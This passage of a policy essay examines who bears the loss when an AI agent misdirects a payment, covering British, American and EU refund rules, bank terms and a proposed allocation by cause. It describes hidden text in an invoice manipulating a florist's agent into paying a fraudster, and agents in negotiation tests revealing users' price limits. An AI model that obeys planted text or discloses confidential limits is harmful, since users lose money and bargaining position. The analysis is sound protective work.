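### Refunds for people who were tricked

Britain also has a refund scheme for authorized push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten employees and modest turnover. The scheme covers domestic transfers up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, as Freshfields explains. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, so the florist would get at least £800, half from each bank.

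It is doubtful whether she qualifies. The scheme's rules define this kind of fraud as conduct that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", which here can include a microenterprise, into transferring money. The fraudster manipulated her software without her knowledge. RUSI concludes that such a payment may be refused both types of refund, one because the payment was authorized and the other because no person was deceived.

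She has a reasonable argument that deceiving the tool a business uses to pay its bills is a way of deceiving the business. Parliament dealt with a similar problem in criminal law. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device, whether or not a human is involved. The refund rules have no such provision, but adding one may not need new legislation. The statute behind the scheme requires only that the payment followed "fraud or dishonesty". The regulator chose the narrower wording and could change it.

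### The same £900 lost in other ways

The florist's chances of a refund depend heavily on how the payment went wrong. The table applies British law and assumes that her bank is sound and she reports the problem promptly.

| Cause | What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent misread a digit and paid an unrelated account | The bank followed the number it received, so it owes no refund, but must make reasonable efforts to recover the money |
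| Stolen credentials | A thief copied the agent's token from the shop's laptop | The bank refunds the payment, less up to £35, unless it proves fraud or gross negligence by the florist |
| Operator breach | An intruder stole the tokens of every customer from the operator's server | The bank refunds the payment and can claim from the operator if the operator is a licensed payment initiator and was at fault |
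| Operator insolvency | The florist had prepaid £900 to the operator, which failed before paying the grower | No payment refund; she claims a share of whatever the operator safeguarded |

English law lets people recover payments made by mistake, so after an agent's error the florist can usually demand her £900 back from the recipient. This works if the recipient is honest and still has the money. The florist may also have a claim against the operator, because a business that supplies a service must normally use reasonable care and skill. The operator's terms will probably limit that claim. A court can strike out an unreasonable limit, but suing over £900 is hardly worth the trouble.

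A user is in a stronger position to recover her money if a thief stole her credentials than if a thief manipulated her agent, even though the loss is the same. Users therefore have an incentive to describe every loss as credential theft, and banks have an incentive to blame the agent.

### American consumers and the person they gave access to

The main American law on consumer payments, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects people whose bank accounts are used without their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, sets out the limits on their losses. A consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for reports within 60 days, and after that there is no cap. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

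The Act excludes transfers by someone whom the consumer "furnished with the card, code, or other means of access", until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, for example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members benefit if the exception applies, warns that consumers may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes, though it considers it unclear "at best" whether the exception applies to AI.

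The Association's summary wrongly describes the exception as not applying if the consumer benefited from the transfer. Under the Act, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorized, so the benefit counts against a refund.

An agent doesn't fit this exception well, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. A bank could argue that the consumer gave access to the operator, which is an organization, and must pay when the operator's software exceeds what the consumer authorized. Or it could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer. A consumer whose agent obeyed text planted by a fraudster has a good answer to both arguments. The fraudster started the transfer by taking over the agent, much as a criminal might use a virus to take over a home computer, and the consumer never gave the fraudster access. If the agent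 made a mistake and no fraudster was involved, the consumer will probably bear the loss.

A separate rule for credit cards limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, unless the user of the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A shop or bank that sees a valid card token may reasonably believe the agent has authority, whatever the cardholder privately told the agent. The card networks voluntarily waive the $50, but only for transactions that count as unauthorized. Consumers can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived, which helps if an agent orders from a fake shop.

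### American businesses and reasonable security

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only personal accounts, so it gives an American business such as a florist almost no protection. Business transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some version. Under Article 4A, a customer is normally bound by an order it didn't authorize if the bank checked the order with an agreed security procedure, acted in good faith and can show that the procedure was commercially reasonable. The customer isn't bound if it proves that the breach came from neither its own trusted people nor its own systems.

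Two court decisions show how much liability for stolen funds depends on the bank's security procedure. In 2009 thieves took about $589,000 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, over several days. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in 2010 after declining its bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer. Another appeals court left the loss with the company.

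A business that turns down a second approval and lets its agent pay alone looks much like Choice Escrow. A bank that knows an agent is placing orders and ignores its own fraud alerts looks more like Patco's bank. A business can instruct its bank in writing to accept payments only to listed accounts. If the bank then pays an unlisted account, it generally can't rely on the security procedure.

A payer tricked by an altered invoice may bear the loss, because an American bank can usually pay by account number even if the name doesn't match. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Studco, a metal manufacturer that had sent more than $550,000 to scammers after receiving an email with false bank details. The credit union that received the money wasn't liable, because it had no actual knowledge of the mismatch.

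### Programs that make contracts

The law generally attributes a program's actions to whoever uses it. In almost every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets "electronic agents" form contracts even if no human reviewed their actions. The Act lets a person undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't give a program's owner the same right when the program makes the mistake.

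The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether an AI agent could itself owe its user the duties of agency law, such as loyalty. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of that law, it could not, because programs are treated as instruments of the people who use them. The company that operates the agent, however, can owe these duties. If an operator's agent steers the florist to a grower who pays the operator a commission, ordinary agency law would require the operator to disclose this and get her consent. Her difficulty would be proving that the operator agreed to act for her and didn't merely license her software.

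*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, is the best-known case on mistakes by trading programs. B2C2 used a program to quote prices on Quoine's crypto exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange's software off from outside prices, and most orders disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for such conditions. While automatically closing other customers' positions, the exchange's software bought about 309 ether from B2C2 at roughly that price, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

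A contract can be void if one side knows that the other is making a fundamental mistake. A program made B2C2's trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at B2C2's programmer, because the program could do only what he had written it to do. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the majority held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract. Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought any honest trader watching the screen would have recognized the error at once, and that B2C2 shouldn't profit just because no one was watching.

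The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. Suppose the florist's agent offers £9,000 for £900 of roses, and the grower's agent accepts. No programmer chose either number. A court could ask what the two businesses knew, but their owners may not have known about the deal. Mance's test works better here, because a judge can ask whether a reasonable grower would have seen that the price was absurd. If so, the florist could cancel the deal even though no human noticed the mistake when it was made.

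### The European Union

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, provisionally agreed in November 2025, does not apply yet. Under the agreed text, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, but not one tricked by a fraudster posing as a merchant, such as a flower grower. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to reimburse banks.

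Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number. If a bank fails to do the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payer. This would help a florist in Dublin whose agent pays the wrong account more than any rule about AI. But if the bank reports a mismatch and the agent pays anyway, the bank does not have to refund the payer under this rule.

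The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a misdirected payment, whether the victim is a business or a consumer. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

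American product liability law has similar limits. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought consumers might have claims against agent providers but doubted that many would bring them. Small claims cost too much to pursue, and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing together.

### What the banks have written into their terms

Large American banks have begun to set out by contract who bears the loss. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the full terms deem an agent's transactions to be authorized by the customer "without further verification", and the bank doesn't screen agents' activity even for prompt injection. Customers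 must cancel an agent's access in time and keep evidence that they did.

These terms extend to software a rule the bank already applied to people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything their chosen delegates did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". A Citibank card agreement similarly makes cardholders pay for purchases by anyone they let use the account. The comparison with people is imperfect because a customer can interview a bookkeeper before giving him access and sue or report him afterwards, and hidden text in a stranger's invoice can't take control of him.

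Other banks have combined similar terms with restrictions on access. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing Wired, describes access blocks at JPMorgan Chase and PNC and a Bank of America warning not to give AI systems login details. Citi's user agreement also cautions customers about outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America will limit agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

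Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu notes that they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. An agent that does this well helps the customer at the bank's expense, so a bank's safety concerns deserve some skepticism when it blocks agents altogether.

A contract can't remove a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law". If planted instructions make a payment unauthorized under the Act, the new terms don't change that. The terms matter most to businesses and to consumers who give up on a valid claim after reading them.

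Regulators are reportedly examining whether lenders are unfairly trying to hold customers responsible for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Lawyers expect the courts to get involved, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

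### Four answers, and what each would encourage

Under the banks' terms, the florist would bear the £900 loss. She chose the agent and set its limits, and she could have restricted it to saved accounts. But she can't test a model for hidden weaknesses or read text that is invisible on her screen. The loss also hurts a small shop far more than it would a bank. If users bear every loss, they will be more careful about which agents they use, but banks and operators will have little reason to add safeguards.

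Consumer advocates generally want the bank to refund the customer first. American groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long asked Congress to extend refunds to people tricked into paying, and to split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Banks can afford this, and only the receiving bank could have refused to open an account for the fraudster. But banks might respond by blocking agents entirely. Freshfields warns that payment firms' total exposure could be large because agents can authorize payments so fast, and suggests that these firms share the risk with agent developers by contract.

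The operator had the best chance of preventing the florist's loss, because it could have saved the grower's account number after the first payment and refused to accept a new one from an email. A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Operators can fairly reply that users choose the limits and that nobody has built a model that always resists planted text. Those are good reasons to check payments outside the model, but they don't justify charging users for failures. The main weakness of holding operators liable is that a new operator may not have enough money to cover the loss.

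The Korea Daily reports that Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to be directly responsible for transaction accidents. The largest developers can pay, and liability would give them a reason to make models harder to manipulate. But a developer that only supplies the model doesn't know the florist's suppliers or see where the money goes. It would have to raise its prices to cover its most careless customers' mistakes or forbid payments altogether, and developers of free models couldn't charge for the risk.

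Developers should pay if they misrepresent how well a model resists attack or hide a serious flaw. When a developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI and Meta do with their consumer assistants, it should have the same liability as any other operator.

### An allocation by cause

No single party should bear every loss. Under the following allocation, the bank promptly refunds the user, and the cost then passes to whoever could most easily have prevented the payment. This goes beyond current law in most countries.

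| Cause | Florist's case | Who pays her | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the mandate | She allowed only saved accounts, and the agent paid a new one | Her bank, in full | The operator, or the bank if it held the list and ignored it |
| Inside the mandate, but manipulated | She allowed any invoice up to £1,000, and hidden text changed the account | Her bank, less a small deduction | The operator pays half, and the two banks share the other half |
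| Inside the mandate and merely unwise | The agent bought roses for £900 that another grower sold for £700 | Nobody | The florist, unless the operator was careless, misdescribed the agent or hid a commission |

With a £100 deduction, the manipulated payment would cost the operator £400 and each bank £200. Other shares would be defensible, but the operator and both banks should each pay enough to have a reason to prevent such losses. The deduction gives the florist a reason to set narrower limits, without ruining her if she doesn't. A bank that failed to check the payee's name should pay more, and so should an operator whose agent ignored a mismatch warning.

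Users have to bear the losses from unwise payments, because otherwise anyone could make a purchase, regret it and blame the agent. Stock traders would gain the most, since they could keep their profits and recover their losses. Some cases will be hard to classify. If an agent reveals the florist's maximum price to a grower, as the models in Liu's negotiation tests often did with users' limits, it stays within her budget but discloses information she gave it in confidence. An operator that markets an agent as a skilled negotiator should compensate her if it can be shown how much the disclosure cost her.

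If the florist downloads a free agent and runs it herself, there is no operator to pay half the loss. She should bear that half, since only she could have added a payee check. The banks would still owe their share.

### Money behind the promise

A right to compensation is worth little against an operator that has run out of money. Suppose an operator pays 50,000 invoices a month, averaging £900, and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. Those five payments a month would total £54,000 a year, which the operator could cover by adding 9p to its fee for each invoice.

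If one hidden instruction works on the agents of 2,000 customers in a single afternoon, the loss is £1.8 million, equal to 33 years of losses from ordinary mistakes. Fees can't cover that, so the operator needs capital, insurance or a shared fund.

British law already requires a firm that only initiates payments to have professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee, plus starting capital of €50,000, which would cover about 50 payments of £900. Regulators could instead tie the amount to the most that an operator's agents can lose before someone stops them. An operator with a strict system-wide cap would then need much less capital than one without it, and would save money by lowering the cap.

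Insurance is useful if the insurer charges operators less when they use safeguards that work, such as a list of approved recipients. Users should check what the operator's policy excludes, because it may not cover prompt injection or dishonesty by the operator's directors. If the operator goes bankrupt, the UK's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets users claim directly from its insurer, but only for losses the policy covers.

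Insurers worry that one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Requiring insurance could therefore keep small operators out of the market if nobody will sell it to them. Regulators could accept a bank guarantee or money in a separate account instead.

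A compensation fund could cover the remaining losses. British travel companies pay £2.50 per customer into a fund that refunds people when a company selling package holidays with flights fails. A similar levy on agent payments would protect users of a bankrupt operator, but a flat fee makes careful operators subsidize careless ones. The fund should charge more to operators with weak limits or a record of losses. It also needs money before the first failure, so that users don't have to depend on a government fund meant for other people, as Synapse's customers did.

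### Who has to produce the logs

Who bears the loss depends on whether a payment fell outside the mandate, resulted from manipulation of the agent, or was merely unwise. The florist can show what she approved, and the bank can show where the money went, but the operator has the invoice as the agent read it. Signed mandates would show the bank what she authorized, but not whether hidden text in the invoice manipulated the agent.

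The agent's operator should have to produce its logs, say within ten business days of a dispute. If the logs are missing or incomplete, the payment should count as outside the mandate and the operator should bear the loss. Otherwise, an operator could reduce its liability by deleting the evidence. Similarly, in claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.

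British payment law already puts some of the burden of proof on firms. A bank's record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized a payment. If a licensed firm initiated the payment, that firm has to show that its own part of the process worked. Neither rule requires anyone to keep a record of what an AI agent read, so regulators would need to add that requirement.

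The bank should refund the florist before the argument over the logs begins, because she has a grower to pay. If the logs later show that she invented the hidden text, the bank can take the refund back.

Users who run their own agents would have to produce their own logs, and many won't have any. Proving that they revoked an agent's access should be easier for users than it is under Wells Fargo's terms. The bank or operator should issue a dated receipt whenever a user cancels an agent's access, so that the user doesn't have to prove months later that the cancellation went through.
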